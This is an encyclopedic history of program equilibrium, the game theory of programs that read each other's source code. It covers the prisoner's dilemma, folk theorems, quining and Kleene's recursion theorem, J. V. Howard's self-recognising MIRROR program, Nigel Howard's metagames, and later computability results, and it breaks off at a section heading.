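# Program equilibrium in economics and computer science, from McAfee and Howard to Tennenholtz and Kalai

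## One-shot games between programs that can read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player submits a computer program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs the player's move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the name in *Program Equilibrium* in 2004, twenty years after the economist R. Preston McAfee described the idea in an unpublished paper. It is attractive mainly because it makes cooperation stable in games that people play only once, where ordinary game theory predicts no cooperation.

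### The prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all writing on the subject starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and Albert Tucker named. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (C) and confession "defecting" (D).

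J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the game the following payoffs, with Row's number before Column's:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection strictly dominates cooperation for Row because it earns one unit more in either case, and by symmetry the same holds for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

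Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may be mixed, which means the player picks actions at random with chosen probabilities. Repeating the game a fixed number of times still leads to defection. Neither player can gain by cooperating in the last round, so both defect. They then have nothing to gain by cooperating in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

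### Minimax payoffs and the folk theorem

Howard's numbers have a convenient structure. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and hands the other player 2. If Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column, independently, with probability $q$, their expected payoffs are

$$u_{\text{Row}} = 1 - p + 2q, \qquad u_{\text{Column}} = 1 - q + 2p.$$

A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible:

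$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. Row's best response to any $q$ is $p = 0$, which yields $1 + 2q$, and Column makes that as small as possible by setting $q = 0$. The minimax payoff is therefore 1 for each player. Payoffs are *individually rational* if they give every player at least the minimax payoff.

Payoffs are *feasible* if some way of playing the game produces them, but authors differ on which ways count. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently from payoffs that need correlated play, in which something like a shared coin coordinates the random choices. The distinction doesn't matter with Howard's payoffs, since independent mixing already reaches every average of the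 four cells, but it does in other games. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, and each has a different favourite. If they meet, the one whose favourite they chose gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get nothing. Choosing the café with one toss of a shared coin gives them 1.5 each on average. They can't achieve this by mixing independently, because the payoffs add up to 3 only if the friends never miss each other, and without coordination that requires both always to go to the same café, which gives 2 and 1.

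The prisoner's dilemma payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational fill a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The corner (2.5, 1) arises when Column always cooperates and Row cooperates with probability 1/2. When the game is played once in the ordinary way, only (1, 1) is an equilibrium payoff.

When the game is repeated forever, nearly all the payoffs in the region can be reached in equilibrium. This is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states a version in which any feasible payoffs above every player's minimax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that the players discount the future little enough.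 In the short proof, everyone plays the agreed strategies, and if one player departs from them, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever.

Howard's payoffs determine how patient the players have to be. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, with $\delta$ below 1, permanent cooperation gives each player a weighted average of 2. A player who defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of $3(1-\delta) + \delta = 3 - 2\delta$. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating when $\delta$ is at least one half.

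The threat works only because there is a later round in which to carry it out. A one-shot game has no later round, but when programs can read each other, a program can include the punishment in its text and apply it in the same play in which someone departs from the agreement. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem for games played once. His theorem counts as feasible the payoffs that players can reach by mixing independently, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin let players coordinate on a public random signal, so the two theorems do not cover quite the same payoffs.

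### The program game

Take any ordinary game and call it the *base game*. The *program game* built on it has the same players, but what each of them chooses is a program. For two players, write $p_1(p_2)$ for the action that program $p_1$ returns when it receives the text of $p_2$. The payoff to player $i$ is

$$U_i(p_1, p_2) = u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is that player's payoff in the base game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game: a pair $(p_1^*, p_2^*)$ such that $U_1(p_1^*, p_2^*) \ge U_1(p_1, p_2^*)$ for every program $p_1$ that player 1 could have submitted, and likewise for player 2. The definition has barely changed since 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use it still, though they call the program game a "meta-game". The "open-source game theory"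 of their title is a wider label from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, who study how such programs play against each other whether or not the people who wrote them are in equilibrium.

Letting programs choose the moves changes the game only because the programs can read each other, as the researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's text is an "a" and defects otherwise. Nobody has a reason to submit this program, but it shows where the dominance argument fails. That argument compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. In the program game, only Column's program is fixed, and its action can depend on what Row submits. Against the fifth-character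 program, a program that always defects earns 3 if its own fifth character is an "a" and 1 otherwise.

A more useful program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

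Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises carries over to the program game, because players can use programs that ignore their input and always play the same action. A program that always defects will do so whatever the other program's text is, so the best reply is to defect. Readable programs therefore add equilibria without removing mutual defection, and something else has to explain why players would arrive at mutual cooperation.

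The models also differ in where randomness enters. In Tennenholtz's, a player submits one definite program, which may use randomness when it runs. In Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), players may choose among programs at random, but the programs themselves are deterministic.

### Why simulation can run forever

A more obvious plan than comparing texts is for a program to run its opponent's program, find out what it will do, and respond to that. Howard considered this plan first and saw that it fails when both players adopt it. Row's program begins by running Column's program on Row's text, which begins by running Row's program on Column's text, and so on, so no run ever returns an answer. The actions $p_1(p_2)$ and $p_2(p_1)$ are then undefined, as are the payoffs. The definition of the program game is therefore incomplete without a rule about halting.

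Howard required every program to answer within a set time or number of steps. A program on a fast computer could still simulate one on a slow computer, but two programs with the same limit cannot both fully simulate each other. Tennenholtz restricted the language instead. Programs in *Program Equilibrium* can assign values, compare texts and branch on the result, but they contain no loops, so they always halt. Fortnow wanted to admit arbitrary programs, so he allowed them to run forever but discouraged it by giving a payoff of zero to any program that never answers.

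One can also allow programs that never halt and assign them an action. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a rule that counts a program as defecting if it fails to halt. This makes the payoffs well defined, but the simulation plan still fails. Two programs that each try to copy the other's simulated move will run forever, so both count as defecting and each player gets a payoff of 1.

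Later authors kept simulation but cut off the regress at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a program, due to Oesterheld, that cooperates with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of the nested simulation has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last. The chain ends with probability 1, after $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average (twenty, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05). The last level cooperates, and each level above copies that move. Kovarik and coauthors (2024) analyse a related arrangement, in which the players jointly watch a simulation of their own situation that contains further simulations, each with a small chance of failing. They show that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply directly.

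### How a program can refer to its own text

A program that cooperates only with its exact copy has to compare the opponent's text with its own. Many authors supply each program with its own text as an extra input. Without that input, the comparison seems hard to make, because a program cannot contain a complete copy of itself. The copy would have to contain another copy, and the text would never end.

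The way out is to use one passage twice. Consider this instruction:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out an exact copy of it, including the quotation marks. The quoted phrase contains only half of the text, and the instruction describes how to build the whole from that half. Programmers call a program that prints its own text this way a *quine*, and *quining* is the general technique a program uses to refer to its own full text.

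A program can recognise a copy of itself in the same way, except that it checks the text instead of writing it. Howard's plain-English recogniser consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Whoever follows them checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks, with nothing else after it. An appendix gives a version in the programming language BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions followed by the same eighteen lines stored as data and a line that marks the end.

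Such constructions follow from Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. For every computable procedure $f(x, y)$ whose input $x$ is a program's text, there is a program $e$ that does on every input $y$ exactly what $f$ does on $(e, y)$. If $f(x, y)$ is "cooperate if $x$ and $y$ are the same text, otherwise defect", then $e$ is the self-recognising program, which cooperates with $y$ exactly when $y$ is its own text. Giving programs their own code is therefore convenient but not necessary for the equilibria. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" loosely for both this theorem and the diagonal lemma, its counterpart for formulas in logic.

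### A device found several times

In 2008 Fortnow listed, as one of his questions for future work, whether Kleene's theorem could remove the need to give programs their own code. McAfee and Howard had both used quining for this purpose in the 1980s, but Fortnow cited neither. Howard learned of McAfee's paper only when his own article was about to go to print, and he added a note that McAfee had established the result independently. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld estimated that someone proposed the setting in about 1984 and that others then reinvented it perhaps three times.

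The academic line in economics and computer science runs from McAfee and Howard through Tennenholtz to Ehud Kalai and coauthors and to Fortnow. A separate body of work grew out of online rationalist forums and led to *modal agents*, programs that act on what they can prove about their opponents, which Barasz and colleagues presented in 2014. Notes and reference lists can partly show who learned the idea from whom, though they are better evidence that an author had read a work than that the author had not.

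## 1971 to 1988: metagames, McAfee and J. V. Howard

Before anyone proposed programs that read each other, the game theorist Nigel Howard had worked out what happens when players choose rules for responding to one another. His book *Paradoxes of Rationality* came out in 1971, thirteen years before McAfee's paper. A different Howard, J. V. Howard, wrote the 1988 article that contains the self-recognising program in BASIC. He used Nigel Howard's theory of *metagames* to classify one of his own programs.

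### Rules that respond to rules

Suppose Row and Column may each adopt a rule for responding to the other, instead of choosing a move. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the problems that arise if they may adopt any rule. If Row's rule is "do the same as Column" and Column's is "do the opposite of Row", no pair of moves obeys both rules. If each player's rule is to imitate the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both obey the rules, which don't determine which one occurs. Nigel Howard avoided these problems by building games in levels, so that a rule can respond only to choices from the level below. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had compared versions of a game in which one player or the other sees the opponent's choice before moving.

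The lowest level is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, or PD. One level up is a game called C[PD], in which Row still picks a move but Column picks a rule that assigns a move to each of Row's moves. There are four such rules: cooperate unconditionally (Cu), defect unconditionally (Du), imitate Row (I) and do the opposite of Row (O). With J. V. Howard's payoffs for the dilemma, the game looks like this:

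| | Cu | Du | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Against an imitator, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defection no longer dominates. But the only Nash equilibrium is still mutual defection, with Row playing D and Column playing Du. If Row cooperates, Column's best rules are Du and O, which earn 3, but Row would rather defect against either of them. If Row defects, Column's best rules are Du and I, which earn 1, but Row would rather cooperate with an imitator, so only Du remains.

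In the next game up, RC[PD], Row picks a rule too, one that assigns a move to each of Column's four rules. Row has $2^4 = 16$ of these to choose from. The rules always determine the moves, because Column's rule settles what Row does, and Row's move then settles what Column does. Now let Row's rule be to cooperate with an imitator and defect against everything else. Column faces these results:

| Column's rule | Row's move | Column's move | Row gets | Column gets |
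|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cu | D | C | 3 | 0 |
| Du | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| I | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| O | D | C | 3 | 0 |

Column does best by imitating Row, and Row does best by cooperating with an imitator. Neither can gain by changing rules, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

RC[PD] has 64 combinations of rules, and three of them are equilibria, including the one in the table. In the second, Row cooperates with Cu as well as with I, and Column still imitates. In the third, Row defects against everything and Column plays Du. Only the rule in the table gives Row the best reply to every one of Column's rules. Row's rule in the second equilibrium gets 2 against Cu when it could get 3, and its rule in the third gets 1 against an imitator when it could get 2. So the kind of dominance reasoning that leads to defection in the base game leads to conditional cooperation two levels up. An equilibrium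 with mutual cooperation also exists in CR[PD], where the players' parts are swapped, and in every higher game.

It is less clear how two people in a prisoner's dilemma should use this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory doesn't specify which level they should play on or which of them should be the imitator. Row also needs some reason to trust Column to carry out the rule, because once Row has cooperated, Column would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by imitating. Howard's analysis takes that trust for granted. In *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames* (1976), Nigel Howard called his solution descriptive and not normative. It shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of the metagame, but doesn't recommend that players cooperate.

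Wärneryd proves that the endless sequence of games cannot be replaced by a single game in which each player sees the other's complete strategy, if the players may use every possible rule. Suppose that $S$ is the set of all strategies, and that each strategy assigns C or D to every strategy in $S$, including itself. Let $s'$ be the rule that assigns to each $s$ the opposite of what $s$ assigns to itself, so that $s'(s) \neq s(s)$. This rule differs from every member of $S$ in at least one case, so $S$ did not contain all the rules. If $S$ is finite and has $n$ strategies, there are $2^n$ ways to respond to them, and $2^n$ is always greater than $n$. A player's options in Nigel Howard's games accordingly grow from 2 to 4 to 16, and then to 65,536.

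The proof does not apply to programs, because they can express only some of the possible rules. A program can still run its opponent on the opponent's own text and then do the opposite. But when this program meets its own copy, it enters the endless regress of simulations and never answers, so the contradiction that arises for rules in general does not arise for programs.

### Binmore and the exchange of Gödel numbers

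Ken Binmore, an economist unhappy with the foundations of game theory, made the suggestion that led J. V. Howard to programs. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) remarked that one could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium and make a serious case for each. In the second part of the article, Binmore (1988) explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines.

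*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Binmore argued that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them if they play badly. He compared players guided by a theory that lacked this to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. Binmore then observed that if Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) represent the players, one can suppose that a game is "prefixed by an exchange of the players' Gödel numbers". A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text so that anyone can recover it, so the exchange lets each machine read the other's program.

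Binmore did not conclude that the machines would cooperate, and LaVictoire and colleagues report in a footnote that he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. The exchange of programs makes no difference to a player who reads the opponent's program only to forecast its move, since defection is the best reply to either move, but it does make a difference if the opponent's program reacts to the text it is given.

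J. V. Howard credited Binmore with the idea that players might recognise types of opponent, and described the proposal as players having their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. His reference list of eleven numbered notes includes nothing by Binmore. Both men were at the London School of Economics, so Howard may well have heard the suggestion from Binmore in person.

### McAfee's unpublished paper

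R. Preston McAfee had reached the same idea by 1984 in *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, a typescript from the University of Western Ontario. His doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Some Formal Methods in Policy Formation*, developed a mathematical theory of problem solving and showed that several artificial intelligence programs for problem solving were special cases of it. The dissertation's last part dealt with planning by several agents, both as a team and as opponents in a game.

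According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee's solution to the dilemma was the self-recognising program, which they call CliqueBot, and he identified it by a formula in the language of recursion theory. This is the branch of logic that studies which functions programs can compute, and "effectively computable" is its term for a function that some program computes. It treats programs as whole numbers, so what McAfee needed was a number $e$ whose program cooperates on the input $e$ and defects on every other input. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is one, and the standard proof shows how to find it:

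1. For any number $x$, let $h(x)$ be the number of the program that takes an input $y$ and runs program $x$ on the pair $(x, y)$.
2. Let $k$ be the number of a program that takes a pair $(x, y)$, cooperates if $y = h(x)$, and otherwise defects.
3. Set $e = h(k)$. Given $y$, program $e$ runs program $k$ on $(k, y)$, and that program cooperates exactly when $y = h(k)$, which is $e$.

The number $k$ is both the program to run here and part of its input. Similarly, in J. V. Howard's English version, a passage appears once as instructions and once in quotation marks.

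Howard remarked that standard methods of mathematical logic suffice to show that a program can recognise itself. In a note to this remark, added before printing, he wrote that McAfee had established both "this result, and its application to the PD" (the prisoner's dilemma). Wärneryd lists McAfee and Binmore among those who introduced games between machines that read each other's descriptions, and says that Howard built on the idea. This is correct about Binmore, but Howard's note rules out a debt to McAfee.

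### The masked tournament

J. V. Howard tried to make sense of an old argument for cooperating in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma. Anatol Rapoport had put it forward in 1966, without pressing it hard, and later favoured Nigel Howard's metagames. Douglas Hofstadter revived it in *Scientific American* in 1983. According to the argument, if both players are completely rational and know everything about their situation, Row can expect Column to reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so Row should cooperate to get the better one.

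Howard found this an odd way to reason. He compared it to A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who avoids sin in order to have been saved, and to someone who votes because their own vote makes it certain that many similar people have voted too. To avoid questions about free will and backwards causation, he replaced the people with computer programs and dropped the assumption that they were rational. He had done something similar for statistical inference in 1975.

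He modelled his tournament on the two that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run in about 1980. In Axelrod's first tournament, each program played 200 rounds of the dilemma against every opponent, including a copy of itself, and could remember the opponent's earlier moves. The winner, Rapoport's TIT-FOR-TAT, cooperates at first and then repeats the opponent's previous move. One entry, by J. Graaskamp, already tried to detect a copy of itself, but it could only do so from the opponent's first 56 moves.

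In Howard's imaginary tournament, by contrast, the organisers enter several copies of each program, and each player meets every other player exactly once. A player cannot tell whether it has met a given individual before, but it receives the text of its opponent's program. Players with the same text are of the same type, and a program may keep records of how different types have behaved. But Howard counted stored data as part of the program, so a player that keeps records becomes a new type each time it adds to them, and two copies with different histories would no longer recognise each other as the same type.

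Howard's contender is the self-recognising program, which he called MIRROR. He imagined five MIRROR players and five players that always defect, each playing the other nine once. Every opponent defects against a defector, so a defector gets 1 in each game and 9 in total. A MIRROR player gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, or $4 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 = 13$.

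The numbers five and five are not essential. With $m$ MIRRORs and $n$ defectors, the totals are

$$\text{MIRROR: } 2(m-1) + n, \qquad \text{defector: } m + n - 1,$$

and the difference is $m - 1$. One MIRROR on its own does exactly as well as the defectors, and any larger number does better.

### How the BASIC program checks a listing

The BASIC program in Howard's appendix reads another program's listing and reports "Same Program" or "Different Program". It keeps a second copy of its own instructions in DATA statements, which are BASIC's way of storing text inside a program.

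The program goes through its stored text twice. On the first pass, it checks the opponent's instructions by putting the correct line number in front of each stored line and comparing the result with the next line of the opponent's listing. When it reaches the stored word STOP, it returns to the start of its data and repeats the process, now also inserting the word DATA after each line number. This second pass checks that the opponent has stored the same instructions in the same way. The program then checks for END. At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

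Replacing the program's two messages with C and D, in both the instructions and the stored copy, turns it into a player of the prisoner's dilemma that still recognises itself. It compares the other program's listing with its own line by line and never runs the other program, so it always finishes after at most 37 comparisons, one for each line of its own listing.

### One extra space

Howard saw the main weakness of this approach. Anyone can copy the listing, insert extra spaces in one line and make the same change in the matching DATA statement. The new program recognises its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. If all ten players in Howard's tournament were MIRRORs with identical text, each would get 18, but if five of them had the extra spaces, each of the ten would get 13, even though both versions have the same purpose.

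This was the first published statement of an objection that people have raised against self-recognising programs ever since. Howard commented that some people in real life also cooperate only within groups that differ in tiny ways. He thought it "a genuine problem" how to cooperate with more kinds of opponent without becoming open to exploitation by those who don't cooperate in return. LaVictoire and colleagues took up this problem in 2014 and illustrated it with Howard's and McAfee's programs. Howard's was in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula, so the programs would have defected against each other even with an interpreter that could run both.

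Howard's answer to a different objection provided a partial remedy. The objection was that two players with the same program are really one individual, so they face no real dilemma. Howard replied that a more sophisticated program could look for the subroutine its opponent uses to play the dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine is the same as its own. The two programs might have nothing else in common. They could even keep records of past games, as long as the subroutine did not consult them. He compared the shared subroutine to a gene and the players to twins, who are separate people.

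Howard gave no listing for this version, and it is harder to build than the original. A program could contain the right subroutine, call it, ignore its result and defect. The other player would have to verify that its opponent plays whatever the subroutine returns, which no general method can do for arbitrary programs. The tournament rules could fix this by having the organisers call each player's subroutine directly, but then the subroutine would in effect be the whole player, and an extra space inside it would again prevent cooperation.

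The comparison with genes raises a similar difficulty. Biologists had considered a "green-beard" gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them generous to others who have it. Such a gene is vulnerable to mutants that have the beard without the generosity. Howard argued that MIRROR avoids this problem because its label is the gene itself, so nothing can have MIRROR's complete text and behave differently. This holds for complete texts but not for programs that merely contain a shared subroutine, since a mutation elsewhere in the program can change what the player does.

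Howard also wanted to show that his result did not depend on the players being related. When relatives share genes, the payoff to the common genes is the sum of the two players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4, cooperation by one player 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. He noted that one could also write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises its own copies. One way is to give them identical texts apart from a label, 1 or 2, and have each look for its own text with the other label. Howard called this a model of symbiosis. In a two-player program game, P and Q are in equilibrium just as two MIRRORs are.

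### Fast programs and slow ones

Howard also used the time limit on computation to get cooperation in another way. Suppose some players run on fast computers and others on slow ones, and a fast player always has time to work out what a slow player will do against it. The fast player can then make the same move. Howard called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT and identified it as a first-level metagame strategy in Nigel Howard's sense. It is the imitator from C[PD].

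A slow player that meets TAT-FOR-TAT gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, since the fast player will have forecast either move. Howard compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. He advised anyone writing a slow program to store a copy of the fast program's listing. The slow program cooperates if its opponent matches the stored listing or is a copy of itself, and otherwise defects.

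These two strategies are close to the cooperative equilibrium of RC[PD], in which one player imitates and the other cooperates only with an imitator. The difference in speed determines which player imitates, which the metagame left open. Like Nigel Howard's levels, it also prevents a regress, because only the fast program simulates its opponent. However, the slow program recognises the fast one by its exact text, so whoever writes the slow program needs the fast program's listing in advance.

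The arrangement favours the fast players. If several people write slow programs independently, the slow types defect against each other, but all cooperate with the fast type. Suppose there is one fast player and three slow types, with three players of each slow type. The fast player gets 2 from every game, 18 in all. Each slow player gets 2 from the fast player, 4 from its two copies and 6 from the other slow players, 12 in all.

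Howard then considered replacing the time limit with a requirement that every program stop eventually. A program could simulate its opponent for some number of steps $N$, copy the opponent's move if the simulation had produced one by then, and otherwise defect. Programs with larger $N$ could forecast the moves of more opponents. For every program there would be another that could forecast it, so no "godlike" program would be superior to all the rest.

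Predicting an opponent's move isn't enough for cooperation, though. If one of these programs can simulate 1,000 steps and another 1,000,000, the slower program reaches its limit before its simulation of the faster one produces a move, so it defects. The faster program predicts this and defects too. If both were written to cooperate when they ran out of steps, they would cooperate with each other, but an opponent could exploit the slower program by idling for 1,000 steps and then defecting. In Howard's earlier example, the slow players cooperated only because they had the fast program's listing.

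### Resistance to invaders

When Howard claimed that the prisoner's dilemma has a solution in his model, he was thinking of a population and not of two players choosing best replies. If everyone uses the same self-recognising program, every game ends in cooperation, and a small group of invaders with other programs will do badly and die out after a few generations. He took the idea from the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, whose notion of an *evolutionarily stable* strategy dates from 1973. Let $u(s, t)$ be the payoff to a player who uses $s$ against $t$. A strategy $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $t$, either

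$$u(s,s) > u(t,s), \quad\text{or}\quad u(s,s) = u(t,s) \ \text{and}\ u(s,t) > u(t,t).$$

MIRROR meets the first condition against every program, because it gets 2 against its own copy and nothing else can get more than 1 against it. This result is stronger than Howard believed. He thought he had solved the one-shot dilemma in the same sense that TIT-FOR-TAT solves the repeated one. But a player that always cooperates gets 0 from every game among MIRRORs, while among TIT-FOR-TAT players it does as well as they do, so it could spread there by chance and open the way for defectors.

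MIRRORs score more than the average invader as long as they are in the majority. With $m$ MIRRORs and $k$ invaders, each MIRROR gets at least $2(m-1) + k$. The invaders get at most 1 from each MIRROR and average at most 2 in games among themselves, so their average total is at most $m + 2(k-1)$. The difference is at least $m - k$, which is positive when $m > k$. By the same calculation, a majority of MIRRORs with an extra space would drive out the originals.

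Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game, but always defecting isn't evolutionarily stable. A MIRROR does as well against defectors as they do against each other, and better against another MIRROR. If two identical MIRRORs appeared among a thousand defectors, each would finish one point ahead of the defectors. Selection in a population therefore gives cooperation an advantage that Nash equilibrium does not, provided the MIRRORs have exactly the same text.

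Howard found his solution very reminiscent of Rapoport's argument, but similarity plays a different part in each. Rapoport's players assume that they are alike and infer that they will act alike, whereas MIRROR checks whether its opponent is the same program and defects if it is not. Similarity alone would not produce cooperation, since two copies of a program that always defects are also identical, and they get 1 each. MIRROR also avoids Binmore's complaint about the bridge expert, because it does not depend on the opponent playing correctly. It never cooperates with a program that defects.

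An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself, so Howard's result implies that two MIRRORs are in Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. He did not describe his result in those terms, and he considered only the prisoner's dilemma. He did not consider whether programs could sustain other payoffs or do the same in other games.

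## 1990 to 2003: computable players and conditional strategies

In the years after J. V. Howard's article, a few economists continued to study players who are programs and can read each other. Unlike Howard, most of them asked whether a program can always find the best move against the program it faces. In the prisoner's dilemma this is easy, because defecting is the best reply to either move. By that standard MIRROR plays badly. When it meets its copy, which is going to cooperate, it earns 2 by cooperating but could earn 3 by defecting. MIRROR is a best reply only as a choice of program, because the opposing MIRROR would defect against any other program.

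### Looking for the best move

The Cambridge economist Luca Anderlini proved in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games* (1990) that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if it receives all the relevant information. Church's thesis holds that Turing machines can carry out anything intuitively considered a computation, so the limit applies to every player who follows a definite method. It applies even when all the machines are economic optimisers. Anderlini also interpreted the result as a limit on knowledge, meaning that a player cannot always decide whether another player is rational.

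Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) illustrates the difficulty with the payoffs of the two friends who want to meet at one of two cafés. Each friend submits a program that reads the other's. If a program never returns an answer, its owner goes to a default café. Row would like a program that always picks the same café as Column. But Column could submit a contrarian program, which runs Row's program on the contrarian's own text and picks the café that Row's program did not. Any answer Row's program returns is therefore wrong. If Row's program never returns an answer, neither does the contrarian, and both friends go to their default cafés.

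Whether Row has a program that is right against every opponent therefore depends on the defaults. If they differ, the friends miss each other in this last case too, and Row has no such program. If both defaults are the same café, Row can use a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its answer. When this program meets the contrarian or another copier, the simulations go on forever. This endless regress spoiled Howard's simulation plan, but it does no harm here because both friends end up at the default café and meet. Rubinstein generalises this to any base game in which the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium. In such a game, each player has a program that makes a best reply to every opponent.

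Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, looked for other conditions under which programs can act rationally. His two players use computable algorithms that are common knowledge, so each knows both algorithms, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Rational play is possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms. This excludes the contrarian, who is trying to miss a friend. Canning also showed that rationality is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and none is rational on all of them. A player must therefore know roughly what opponents to expect before choosing an algorithm, so Binmore's complaint about the bridge expert who plays well only against correct play seems to apply again.

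### Messages that need not be true

Anderlini returned to Howard and McAfee a few years later. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studied games in which one outcome is better for both players than all the others, such as this one:

| | Column plays α | Column plays β |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays α** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays β** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing β is a Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer the outcome where both choose α. Letting them talk first doesn't obviously help, because they can ignore what they hear and play β anyway. In Anderlini's model, each player's program sends a message, which may be any whole number, and then chooses a move in response to the other's message. The model also includes noise, so with a small probability a player faces a program drawn at random from a wide range instead of the one expected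 in equilibrium. If the probabilities in this noise are computable, the only equilibrium payoffs are 3 each.

The proof constructs a program that can reveal its intention to play α:

1. The program obtains its own Gödel number, by a corollary of Kleene's recursion theorem, and calculates how likely the noise is to produce it.
2. It lists programs in the noise that do not always play α, and continues until the ones it has not listed are, taken together, much less likely than itself.
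3. It works out which messages the listed programs send, and sends a number larger than their sum.

None of the listed programs sends that number, so a player who receives it can be fairly sure the sender will play α, and does best to play α too. The revealing program therefore earns nearly 3. An equilibrium program must earn at least as much, which rules out the equilibrium in which both get 2.

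Anderlini contrasted this with the work of McAfee and Howard, whose machines have to disclose their true Gödel numbers before they play. He classed their approach with arguments that rely on a "secret hand-shake", while his own players have to convey their intentions through messages that could mean anything. This means his result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where a player convinced that the opponent will cooperate does best to defect.

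Anderlini summarised the earlier work as showing that evolutionarily stable strategies always lead to cooperation. This is slightly stronger than Howard's claim that a population of MIRRORs resists invaders, but it is also true, because MIRRORs can invade any population whose programs defect against their own copies, including one that always defects.

### Rubinstein's folk theorem

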